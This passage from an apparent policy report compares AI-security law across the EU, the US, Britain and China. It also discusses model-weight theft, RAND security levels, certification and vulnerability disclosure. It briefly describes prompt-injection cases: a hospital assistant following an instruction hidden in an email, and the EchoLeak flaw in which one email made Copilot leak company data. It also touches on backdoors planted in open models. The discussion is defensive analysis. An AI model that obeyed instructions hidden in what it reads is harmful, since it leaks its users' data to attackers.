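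Both accounts could be right, because ministers often take wide powers that they mean to use narrowly. How much a developer has to do will depend on the detailed rules. Whatever those rules require, Britain would struggle to inspect an office in San Francisco if the company and the American government both refused, but it could make cooperation a condition of selling in Britain.

### China

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. A new article on AI commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, developing ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring. The article imposes no specific duty on developers.

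Developers' duties come from older parts of the law. Anyone who owns or runs a network, or provides services through one, is a "network operator" and must protect the network under a graded scheme, with stricter requirements for more important systems. The scheme surely covers a developer's training servers. It covers model weights only as data on those servers, since the law has no separate rules for them.

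China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, but not research or internal use. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. "Security" here includes control over the model's output, so a service could pass the assessment even if its model weights are poorly protected.

The Cyberspace Administration of China coordinates enforcement, and the police run the graded scheme. The amendments raised the maximum fine for the most serious failures to 10 million yuan, roughly $1.4 million. The authorities can also suspend a business or revoke its licence, which would probably deter a large company more than a fine. The amended law also lets them act against foreign organisations whose conduct endangers China's cybersecurity in general. The earlier version mentioned only harm to critical infrastructure.

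### Coverage compared

The table shows the position in December 2026. It leaves out criminal law, which all four jurisdictions can use against a thief.

| | Weights | Training infrastructure | Deployed product | Who is bound | Who acts | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, for the largest models | Yes, for the largest models; data centres under NIS2 | Reporting now; most security requirements from December 2027 | Developers, manufacturers, operators in listed sectors | AI Office; national authorities | 3% of turnover or €15 million under the AI Act |
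| US, federal | No general duty | No general duty | Sector rules only | Deployers such as banks and hospitals | Sector regulators | Varies by sector |
| California | Yes, as the developer's own framework provides | Only as far as the framework covers it | No general security standard for AI | Large frontier developers | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| Britain | No specific duty | Cloud providers now; data centres once the bill takes effect | Mainly through duties on essential services | Operators of listed services | Sector regulators | £17 million under the 2018 regulations |
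| China | Only as data on a network | Yes, under the graded scheme | Assessment of some public services | Network operators, providers of public AI services | Cyberspace Administration; police | 10 million yuan; suspension or loss of licence |

The sanctions differ even more than the duties. For a developer with worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is €600 million, while California's maximum for a single violation is less than a five-hundredth of that. How well these penalties deter violations may depend more on whether regulators impose them than on their size, and nobody yet knows how often the AI Office will issue fines.

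Coverage is probably thinner elsewhere. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a Beijing-based organisation with Chinese and foreign contributors, assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August. Most had set up institutions but were weaker at technical testing and checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for an indicator that combined data governance, supply chain security and oversight of open-source software. The assessment may miss unpublished government arrangements, which are likely to exist in security.

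### A model stolen abroad

Suppose a large American developer trains a frontier model in California, keeps a backup with a hosting company in Britain, and sells access to customers in Germany. Thieves then copy the British backup.

The EU imposes the firmest duty on the developer, although the model was neither trained nor stolen there. The developer sells access in Germany, which puts the model on the EU market, so Article 55 applies wherever the company is based. The duty extends to the backup because it is a copy of the same model, and the developer's protection would hardly be adequate if one copy were unguarded. The AI Office can demand documents and impose a fine, but it cannot send inspectors into a British data centre unless Britain agrees.

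In California, whether the developer broke the law depends on its written framework. If the framework promised to encrypt every copy and the stolen one was unencrypted, the attorney general has a case, but if it was vague about backups, there may be no violation. The developer does not have to report the theft to California as a critical safety incident until someone has been hurt or property has been damaged. Federal law imposes no general duty.

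In Britain, the 2018 regulations require the hosting company to take appropriate security measures if it is a cloud provider. A host that only rents out space and power for other people's servers will have no such duty until the new bill takes effect. The developer has no duties under the 2018 regulations because it is only the host's customer.

Even a regulated host might not have to report the theft, because the 2018 regulations chiefly concern whether a service keeps running, and copying a file does not interrupt it. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that the government has since broadened the test in the bill by widening the data that companies must consider. This change may require companies to report such a theft in future.

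Small changes to the facts would remove most of these duties. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations would normally fall below both the European and the Californian thresholds, leaving only whatever duties the host had. If the developer had sold access in Brazil instead of Germany, Article 55 would not apply. If it had never released the model, it would be doubtful whether Article 55 applied, though SB 53 would still apply. If the backup had been in a country without rules for hosting companies, nobody at the site of the theft would have had a legal duty to prevent it.

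No one in any of these versions has a clear duty to warn the people the thief may attack next. The next victim could be a power company in Kenya, where the developer has no customers and the host has no servers. Kenyan law can require the power company to defend itself, but it cannot make a British host disclose what was stolen.

### Five relations between international and national regimes

An international institution could respond to these gaps in five ways, which take progressively more power from governments, though the order is only rough.

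An international institution can harmonise national laws by getting states to legislate similar duties. Under a common rule on model weights, a developer would have the same duties whether its customers were in Germany or Brazil. Harmonisation does not always need an institution, however. According to Hogan Lovells' *The UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, the British bill matches NIS2 in many respects, although Britain has left the EU and no joint body required it to do so. Copying another jurisdiction's law is quick, but each government copies only the parts it wants, and the British bill covers fewer sectors than NIS2 and does not make managers personally liable.

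Under recognition, the laws stay different, but one authority accepts another's results. The EU already does this between two of its own laws. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration covers it. Between countries, recognition would let the AI Office accept a British audit of the British backup. This would spare the developer a second audit, but it would do nothing about a copy that no authority had examined.

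When an institution coordinates agencies, each agency keeps its own powers but acts together with the others. In a small example from the Omnibus, a national authority can ask the AI Office to act on an AI system that only the Office may supervise. Within four months, the Office must either say that it intends to act or explain why it refuses. That may be fast enough for a compliance dispute, but it is far too slow for a stolen model. Agencies handling the British theft would need to share evidence within hours, probably before they knew whose law had been broken.

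An institution might fill gaps by doing work that no national regime does, such as warning the Kenyan power company or lending investigators to a country that has none. The World Internet Conference's report similarly recommends evaluation tools and case studies that more countries could use. This kind of institution is the easiest to add to existing law because it takes no power away from anyone. However, it needs money from the states that already have these services and would benefit least.

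The EU can override its members' national law, meaning that its decisions prevail over theirs. The Commission has exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models, so Germany's authorities cannot fine a developer under Article 55 even if they think the Commission is too lenient. The members accepted this after decades of building a common court, parliament and market. Governments that share none of those are unlikely to accept it for AI security alone, and the American position at the Security Council suggests that the United States would refuse.

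### National security exemptions

All four regimes keep some national security matters outside the remit of their ordinary cybersecurity regulators. Under the EU's founding treaty, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, so the AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act have their own exemptions, and neither requires a state to disclose information if doing so would be contrary to its essential security interests. In the United States, separate authorities protect "national security systems", which CISA's directives do not cover.

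China leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission. Its Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. In Britain, a new bill would let ministers issue national security directions, according to BCLP's *Meeting the cyber security challenge*.

The AI Act's defence exemption covers only systems used exclusively for defence. A model that a company sells to the public stays under the Act even if an army also buys it, but a version that the army runs solely for defence is exempt. The British backup would not qualify because it is a commercial copy of a commercial model. An exempt copy on a classified network may hold nearly the same weights, though, and would be just as useful to a thief.

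These exemptions limit all five relations. States can harmonise their civilian laws but exempt their most sensitive systems. They can also recognise each other's certificates and still exclude a supplier. The British proposals from August would let the government order essential services to stop using technology from companies it considers a security risk. A company with a valid foreign certificate could still be excluded because of who controls it.

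Coordination suffers because agencies withhold information. The British government has proposed limiting international sharing under its bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Kenya and Japan are not among them, so British agencies could not use this channel to warn them.

Governments want to keep some of the legal gaps that an international institution would be meant to fill. Gomez and colleagues ran into this problem when they designed a test for deciding which AI incidents should go to an international body. They left military exclusions to existing law, so the test ruled out a case of military AI targeting before anyone had assessed how serious it was.

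States rarely sign a treaty that overrides national law unless it contains an exemption. The world's main trade agreement lets members withhold any information whose disclosure they consider contrary to their essential security interests. Trade judges ruled in 2019 that they could review a government's use of another part of the same exemption, including whether the government had invoked it in good faith. That gives some protection against absurd claims, but a government could plausibly claim that frontier AI affects national security.

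Governments have good reasons to keep such secrets, but a state that claims an exemption usually also decides whether it applies, and even its own parliament may not be able to check. In Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026), the Conservative MP Ben Spencer returned to a minister's assurance, given in answer to his question two weeks earlier, that some part of Parliament could scrutinise security directions that ministers had redacted. A foreign inspector can expect to see very little if British legislators have to ask twice about their own access.

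The exemptions also deprive developers of the help they most need against a foreign intelligence service. Gekker and colleagues consulted specialists, who ranked a national strategy to deter state theft and sabotage as the top priority in AI security. The same agenda calls for governments to share classified intelligence with AI companies. National laws exempt the agencies that would do both. If a foreign service had stolen the British backup, the people who knew most about the theft would probably work at GCHQ, and they could lawfully decide not to tell the AI Office.

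## Shared security standards and mutual recognition of certificates

Before one country can accept another's audit of an AI developer, the two have to agree on what the auditor should check. European countries now share a standard for the security of AI systems in general. The nearest equivalent for protecting a frontier model's weights from a foreign intelligence service is a first draft that leaves open whether parts of it can work.

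### From advice to obligation

Guidelines, technical standards, certificates and legal requirements can all apply to the same security measure, such as encrypting every copy of a model's weights. A guideline recommends the measure and explains why. A technical standard specifies it precisely enough to check, for instance by naming the encryption method and limiting who may hold the keys. A certificate is a statement by a qualified outside body that a particular company met the standard on a particular date. A legal requirement lets a regulator or a court punish a company that leaves a copy unencrypted. Governments can make a voluntary standard binding by citing it in a law or a public contract.

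Europe's standard for AI security began as the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which Britain's NCSC and America's CISA published in November 2023. According to CISA (2023), 23 cybersecurity organisations endorsed the guidelines, which apply to all AI systems, not only frontier models. They included agencies from all the G7 countries, as Security Magazine's *DHS CISA release joint guidelines for secure AI system development* reports, but none from China. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and maintenance. SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) calls them "a curious collection of common sense suggestions". That description fits most security advice, and 23 organisations probably could not have agreed on anything bolder.

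The UK government then rewrote the advice as a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). The code has 13 principles, and its provisions use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Even the requirements bind only companies that choose to follow the code.

Some provisions are specific. A developer has to publish a cryptographic hash (a short number computed from a file) of each model component it distributes, so that recipients can check that nobody has altered their copy. It also has to document where its public training data came from, and should note the address and date of each web page. If someone later discovers that an attacker poisoned a page, the developer can check whether it used the poisoned version.

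The government also intended ETSI, a standards body in France with more than 900 member organisations from over 60 countries, to build on the code. ETSI published its version as a technical specification in April 2025. After consulting national standards bodies, it adopted the text as a European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. The national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. The UK government (2025) had promised to update its code to match, but by May 2026 it had listed no update.

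ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps the code's 13 principles and most of its wording. It requires developers and operators to keep an inventory of their assets, give an AI system only the permissions it needs, test it before release, log what it does, and plan for incidents. For the hospital in the first section, the rule on permissions would have been the most useful, because an assistant that sorts email does not need permission to forward it outside the hospital.

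The standard is much less useful against theft. It requires developers to "put proportionate protections in place" where weights could be confidential. An auditor must first decide what is proportionate, and two auditors could easily disagree. ETSI's companion specification for assessors, TS 104 216, was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

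ETSI (2026) quoted Scott Cadzow, the chair of its AI security committee, as saying that the framework lets organisations have "full confidence" in their AI systems. But the standard itself warns that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even after their operators have applied controls.

### Work at CEN-CENELEC, ISO/IEC and NIST

A European Standard gains legal weight in the EU only when the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal. A company that follows it is then presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty. The Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act, and the EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems partly because these were not ready. Their joint committee, whose work includes cybersecurity, produced CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a review of how assessors check AI products,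 services and organisations. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), experts from that committee helped with EN 304 223, which should reduce the risk of contradictory standards.

Companies can already be certified against two international standards from ISO and IEC, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. Both concern management, meaning who is responsible, how the company assesses its risks, and how it reviews its own work. In principle, a developer could hold both certificates and still protect its model weights only against criminals, as long as it had assessed the risk from foreign states and recorded its decision to accept that risk. ISO/IEC 27090, which deals more specifically with threats to AI systems, was still a draft in 2025. It offers only guidance, so an auditor could not certify a company against it.

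US federal agencies must use NIST's main catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. NIST has been adapting that catalogue to AI through "overlays", which list what to add or change for a particular kind of system. In December 2025 it also published a preliminary draft of a profile that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. ETSI has mapped its own standard to NIST's profile and to Singapore's guidelines. The mapping saves companies some work by showing which requirements correspond, but it does not oblige either country to accept the other's certificates.

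Gekker and colleagues write that there are still no agreed standards for AI security. They want measurable requirements, such as a maximum time for detecting an intrusion, instead of being told to protect model weights "adequately". Several of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security audits and testing to AI developers, and they disclose that it could profit from their recommendations. Their criticism is still right, as the sentence on proportionate protections shows.

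### RAND's security levels

One way to make "proportionate" more precise is to specify the kind of attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, does this. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 specialists and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees. With the specialists' help, they estimated which kinds of attacker could use each method, then assigned defences to five levels, each of which includes all the defences in the levels below it.

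| Level | Attacker it should stop | Example of a measure it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, with copies monitored |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
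| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network |

The speed limit at SL4 works because frontier models are very large files. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and the only line out of the room carries one megabit per second. Copying the model would take 16 million seconds, or about six months, even for a thief who had defeated every other defence. A model's answers to its users are tiny by comparison, so they can still get out. RAND's specialists argued heatedly about this measure, and some thought it would be ineffective and seriously hamper legitimate work.

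RAND did not intend the levels as a standard. Its specialists largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and were divided on SL4 and SL5. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. An auditor can check whether a company has installed the SL5 measures, but nobody can yet certify with confidence that they would work.

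In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for it, written as an overlay on NIST's catalogue. It comes from members of a non-profit task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. It therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings and chips that keep a model encrypted except inside the processor.

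Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but their companies have not necessarily endorsed it. Two of its open questions affect whether the standard could work internationally. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help. If it cannot, a foreign auditor may have to accept the results of secret background checks. They are also unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance link between two sites against attacks by a leading state. If not, a developer may have to carry data between sites on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model in several places.

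Even SL5 would not protect everything worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out a parallel set of five levels for techniques that improve models. An engineer can reveal some of these techniques in a short conversation, so limiting the data that leaves the building does little to protect them.

### Where developers stand

There is little public evidence of which level developers meet. *Security*, an undated talk, estimates that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The blog post *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3. Both are rough estimates, and neither comes from a published audit. Both place the companies' defences below what RAND thinks necessary against a determined state.

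The companies' stated aims are higher, though vague. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 11 developers' policies addressed the security of model weights. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay comparing the companies' plans, reports that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect weights from states. Google DeepMind's plans went up to SL4, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI intended to write a security standard later. According to the essay, none of them, including Anthropic, is likely to be ready in time.

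*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who also led the RAND report, proposes that the US government take on part of this work through a national programme to reach SL5. It also points out that AI models will strengthen attackers who have few resources of their own. This matters for certificates too, because if a criminal gang can do next year what only a state can do today, a company with unchanged defences will have dropped a security level.

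### How mutual recognition works

Governments have had a system for recognising each other's security certificates since 1998. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement covers IT products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards, and has about thirty members. It works as follows:

1. All members use the same standard, the Common Criteria, and the same method for checking products against it.
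2. A manufacturer states what its product protects and against which threats. For common types of product it can use a ready-made set of requirements, known as a protection profile.
3. A laboratory examines the product. The manufacturer pays the bill, but an accreditation body has already checked that the laboratory is competent and impartial.
4. A national certification body, usually part of the government, supervises the laboratory, reviews its report and issues the certificate.
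5. The other members treat the certificate as if they had issued it themselves.

Roughly half the members issue certificates and the others only accept them. Each issuing country must let experts from other members review its certification body periodically. The experts check how the body supervises its laboratories and whether its reports support its conclusions. A country that wants to start issuing certificates must carry out trial evaluations while the experts watch.

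Members recognise each other's certificates only up to a certain assurance level. The Common Criteria have seven such levels, which measure how thoroughly a product was evaluated, not how secure it is. At level 2, evaluators mostly test the product from outside and study its design documents. At level 4 they also read some of its source code, and at level 7 they need a mathematical proof about its design. Until 2014, members recognised certificates up to level 4. Since then the general limit has been level 2, though members still accept up to level 4 for products tested against a profile they developed together. Deeper evaluations depend more on the evaluator's own judgement, which other countries find harder to check. Some European countries trust each other enough to recognise higher levels among themselves.

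Mutual recognition could benefit AI developers greatly. Suppose 10 developers each sell in 8 jurisdictions, and every jurisdiction requires its own security audit. Together, the developers need 80 audits, but only 10 if each jurisdiction accepts the others' certificates. At a hypothetical price of €500,000 per audit, this saves them €35 million. It also improves their security somewhat, because each developer explains its defences to one outside team instead of eight.

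The disadvantage is that all eight jurisdictions then depend on the same audit. Suppose each of the ten developers has one serious flaw, and an audit misses it one time in five. One audit of each developer would miss two of the ten flaws on average. A second audit would reduce that average to 0.4 if the two teams' mistakes were unrelated, but teams that follow the same standard tend to overlook the same things. A country with a lot to lose might sensibly accept foreign certificates for most purposes and still pay for a second audit of the most capable models.

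These savings are also hypothetical for now. Mutual recognition can only spare developers audits that someone would otherwise demand, and none of the laws in the previous section requires a developer to obtain a security certificate for its model weights.

A ceiling on the security levels that countries recognise, like the one in the Common Criteria, would be a more serious limitation. Governments could probably recognise each other's certificates for SL2, where specialists agree on the measures and an audit reveals few secrets. SL4 and SL5 would be much harder, since auditors would need to know exactly how a company keeps out foreign spies. But the case for international rules is strongest for theft by foreign states, so countries have the least need for mutual recognition at SL2, where it would work best.

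### An evaluator close to a rival's intelligence service

If a Chinese laboratory certified a developer, American officials deciding whether to accept the result might suspect that the laboratory had found a flaw, left it out of the report and told Chinese intelligence. China would have similar doubts about American certificates, and with some reason, because the US certification body for the Common Criteria belongs to the National Security Agency.

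Expert peer reviewers who visit a laboratory can see that it has skipped a test or misunderstood a requirement. They can do little to detect a flaw that the laboratory has deliberately concealed, because its report will look the same as an honest report on a product without the flaw. Peer review also does not stop an honest evaluator from learning how the developer's defences work, which is valuable to the evaluator's government whatever the certificate says.

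Members of the Common Criteria arrangement handle this mainly by deciding whom to admit. China and Russia are not members, although both have adopted the text of the Common Criteria as a national standard. Members can also refuse to recognise a certificate if recognising it would conflict with their own laws, and can set extra conditions for equipment in sensitive government systems.

AI security could be divided in a similar way. If the 8 jurisdictions formed one group of 5 and another of 3, with recognition only inside each group, the 10 developers would need 20 audits. That is twice as many as with full recognition, but a quarter of the 80 needed with none. Some of the 20 might never happen, because a government could forbid its leading developer to let a rival government's auditors in. The developer would then have to stay out of the other group's markets or persuade that group to accept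 less evidence.

Both groups could still use the same standard. The World Internet Conference's report, whose contributors include Huawei, Alibaba and the British Standards Institution, calls for countries to coordinate verification so that they can check and compare safety commitments over time. The report does not represent these organisations' positions, but it suggests that countries could agree on a common standard even without common certificates. Chinese and American auditors could then mean the same thing by SL3 without having to trust each other's results.

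A certificate also cannot show whether the developer's own government is a threat, though a foreign customer may worry about this. RAND assumes the attacker is a foreign state, and notes that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against organisations on their own soil.

### Open-weight models

RAND leaves open-weight models out of its security levels because guarding one copy of a file is pointless when anyone can download it. An SL3 certificate for such a model would be meaningless after release but would have some value before it. Someone who stole the model early could use it before defenders had prepared, and an intruder could plant a backdoor that every later user would download.

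Other parts of the ETSI standard still apply after release. A published hash lets users confirm that they have the developer's unaltered file. Records of the training data help them investigate suspected poisoning, and a contact point for reporting vulnerabilities is as useful for an open model as for a closed one. ETSI accepts that some duties fit developers of open models less well. Security updates are one example, since a developer can publish a corrected model but cannot make anyone replace the old one.

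Responsibility therefore shifts to the organisations that run the model. Under the standard, they must repeat a released model's safety and security evaluations before using it, and justify in writing any decision to use a poorly documented model. This makes certification much less efficient. One certificate can cover a closed model that its developer runs for thousands of customers, but an open model may run on thousands of companies' own servers with different settings, and many of those companies will have modified it. A certificate for the original file provides little evidence about a version that someone has trained to stop refusing dangerous requests.

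A certificate for an open model should cover its integrity and documentation but not the secrecy of its weights. An international standard that required every developer of a capable model to keep its weights secret would in effect ban open release of such models. China would almost certainly object, because its companies rely on open models, and so would many users in countries that cannot get the best closed ones. Some models may be too dangerous to publish, but governments should decide that openly on the basis of the risks, as RAND also recommends, rather than leave it to a committee on security standards.

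### Paperwork and age

Critics of certification say that it rewards companies for producing documents. A good example is Windows 2000, which received a Common Criteria certificate in 2002 at level 4, then the highest that members recognised. Less than a year later, the Blaster worm spread around the world through a flaw in the system. The certificate was not false, but it rested on a profile that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users, an assumption that did not hold on the internet. The ETSI standard could have the same weakness, because many of its provisions require a policy, a plan or a record, which a company could produce while remaining easy to steal from.

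The other complaint is that AI changes so quickly that certificates become outdated. It took about two years to turn the British and American guidelines into a European Standard, and national bodies then had almost ten months to endorse it. The leap in hacking ability in AISI's tests took about eight months. A certificate that was accurate in April might have misled customers by December, even if the company's defences had stayed the same.

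ETSI (2026) accepts that occasional audits are not enough for systems that keep changing, and has published a specification, TS 104 008, for continuous auditing. It turns legal requirements into measurements that software can take automatically, so that an auditor learns of a failure when it happens. This would work well for some important things, such as how long a company takes to install security updates or how many copies of a model's weights exist, but software cannot measure whether a foreign intelligence service has recruited an engineer. Continuous auditing also checks a company against the standard as written, so it does not help if the standard is out of date. A live feed of a company's security failures would also be a valuable target for spies.

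A better remedy for the paperwork problem is to have auditors try to break into the company's systems. RAND's SL4 already includes regular attempts to smuggle weights out, both by hand and with automated tools. A company should fail if the testers steal a dummy file, however good its documents are. Gekker and colleagues' specialists ranked specifications for this kind of testing second among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. Irregular also sells such tests and could profit from them, but the idea has merit regardless. The certificate could then name the attacker that the testers imitated and expire after, say, six months or a major change to the company's systems.

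Frequent attack tests would cost more than reading documents, and few people can imitate a leading state's hackers. Many of them work for governments, which again raises the problem of trusting the evaluator. These objections matter less for ordinary organisations. If basic good practice stops most attacks, as the NCSC found, even a basic certificate does some good when a company has to install software updates to get one.

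## Exchanging information on vulnerabilities and threats

Before a company can install a security update, someone has to find the flaw and report it to the software's maker, and the maker has to fix it. Security teams have cooperated on this across borders since around 1990, mostly through private arrangements that needed no treaty. AI tools can now find flaws faster than maintainers fix them, and some governments want to be told about flaws before the public is.

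### What defenders tell each other

Some vulnerabilities in AI systems are ordinary bugs in the software around the model, such as a server that lets anyone download files without a password. Engineers fix these like any other software bug. Other vulnerabilities lie in the model's behaviour, as when the hospital assistant followed an instruction hidden in an email.

A flaw in a web browser is the same whether an AI tool or a person finds it. But when people search with AI tools, the browser's maker receives many more reports, and somebody else with a similar tool is more likely to find the same flaw.

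Threat intelligence is information about attackers, such as the internet addresses they use, the programs they leave behind and the organisations they target. Defenders can usually share it more freely than details of unpatched flaws, which other attackers could exploit. Sharing an attacker's address, for example, mostly hurts that attacker. The main reason to keep threat intelligence secret is that sharing it can reveal how defenders were watching the attacker.

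### Flaws that have no patch

Developers cannot fix a model's tendency to follow hidden instructions by replacing particular lines of faulty code, as a software patch does, because the tendency arises from billions of weights together. They can instead train the model on examples of the attack, filter what it reads, or limit what it may do. These measures lower the attacker's success rate, but a reworded version of the attack often still works.

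Flaws in AI models are hard to catalogue. The main international catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each publicly known flaw a number and lists the product, the affected versions and the defect. A hidden instruction might succeed seven times in ten, stop working when the developer updates the model, and also work on two competitors' models. The cataloguers would have to decide whether that is one flaw or three, and at what success rate it counts as fixed.

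CVE works better when the weakness belongs to a particular product. For instance, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, known as EchoLeak, received a CVE number in 2025. The flaw meant that a single email could make the assistant leak company data. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers.

Gekker and colleagues would extend the existing formats to cover attacks on models instead of starting a separate catalogue. They also point out that knowledge of a model's flaws may become useless within months, as developers replace the model. A rough warning issued promptly is therefore more useful than a perfect catalogue entry a year later.

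### How coordinated disclosure works

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public. It usually goes like this:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteers who maintain the software.
2. The vendor reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. If the vendor does not answer, or the flaw affects many vendors' products, a coordinating CSIRT steps in. NIS2 requires every EU member state to appoint one.
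4. An organisation authorised by the CVE programme assigns a number, so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same flaw.
5. The vendor writes and tests a fix. It may give distributors an early copy under embargo, a promise to stay silent until an agreed time.
6. The vendor publishes the fix and a description together, and operators install it.

Finders often set a deadline because some vendors would otherwise never act. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally allows 90 days.

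Two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by perhaps 70% of the world's websites, tested this process in 2026. They could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that an outside audit had pointed to one of them in 2024, but PHP's small security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix that would not break other software. The team recognised how serious the flaws were only after the security firm Calif, which had used an OpenAI model, reported them on 11 August 2026. Another firm, Wiz, found both flaws independently. Over the next two months, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, PHP's maintainers led work on the fixes while OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others prepared protections.

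The secrecy failed in the last few days. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the release. Then the flaws' CVE numbers leaked, rumours spread on social media, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its working attack. PHP brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October. Early that morning, according to the PHP Foundation, the distributor Chainguard broke the embargo by publishing software that contained the fix. Attackers could then study the fix while other users were still waiting for it.

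*How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) calls the process in some ways a model for cooperation, but one that broke down "at the moment of truth". That is fair, but even a perfect embargo would not have helped many PHP users, because the fix covers only versions 8.2 and later. At least 758,000 of the 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP used versions that no longer receive updates, and researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might not get a patch.

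PHP's difficulties before August were at least as serious. The maintainers had known about one flaw for two years but lacked the people to fix it. Even the emergency release relied on a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, to prepare installable packages, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). Funding maintainers might have helped more here than adding another reporting channel.

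### The catalogue, the databases and the networks

Organisations worldwide use CVE numbers, but the US government pays for the catalogue. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs it under a contract with CISA, and more than 400 organisations in many countries assign the numbers. In April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract was about to expire, and at the last moment CISA extended it for 11 months. The programme was still running in 2026, when both PHP flaws received numbers.

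If CVE's funding stopped, the old entries would survive, but new flaws might get different identifiers in different countries. A hospital's scanning software could then miss a warning because it was searching for a different identifier. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened a European database in May 2025 that assigns its own identifiers but draws heavily on CVE. It would be a good starting point for a replacement, but it can't yet replace CVE. Shared funding for CVE would be among the cheapest and least controversial measures an international institution could arrange, since rival states already use the identifiers, which reveal nothing secret.

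FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, has connected CSIRTs since 1990 and has more than 700 member teams. It helps teams find and trust each other and maintains common conventions such as the Traffic Light Protocol, but does not run their operations. Under this protocol, senders mark a message red for named recipients only, amber or green for wider circles, and clear for anyone.

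FIRST is a private body, but governments still affect who can belong. It suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls, and suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. A Russian hospital may run the same vulnerable software as a German one, and criminals who break into the hospital's machines can use them to attack others, but governments seldom give these risks much weight during a war.

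Companies also share information within their industries through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). Banks, for example, warn each other about criminals who target banks. The nearest equivalent for AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security.

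### The case for a sharing centre for AI

In a July 2026 study, Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts through interviews and a workshop. Information and incident sharing ranked second for importance, based on scores from the workshop's 14 participants, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The cost-effectiveness score also accounted for how difficult the work would be, as judged by seven other experts, and how much others were already doing.

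These rankings reflect the opinions of a small group. Two of the three authors from Irregular, the security-testing company, are co-founders with equity, and the company's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND had independent reviewers check whether these interests had influenced the recommendations. The disclosure does not list information sharing among the proposals that would directly help either company, so there is less reason to suspect bias in its ranking than in those of audits and attack testing.

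The study's chapter on sharing proposes an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI, or a similar body. A few companies hold most of the important knowledge about attacks on frontier models, and at present one of them can suffer an attack that another has already seen. According to the chapter, competition law, liability and contracts are obstacles to sharing. Regulators might suspect collusion if rivals meet regularly, and a frank report could become evidence in a lawsuit. The chapter suggests legal protection for companies that report in good faith, and membership rules to discourage firms from taking information without contributing any.

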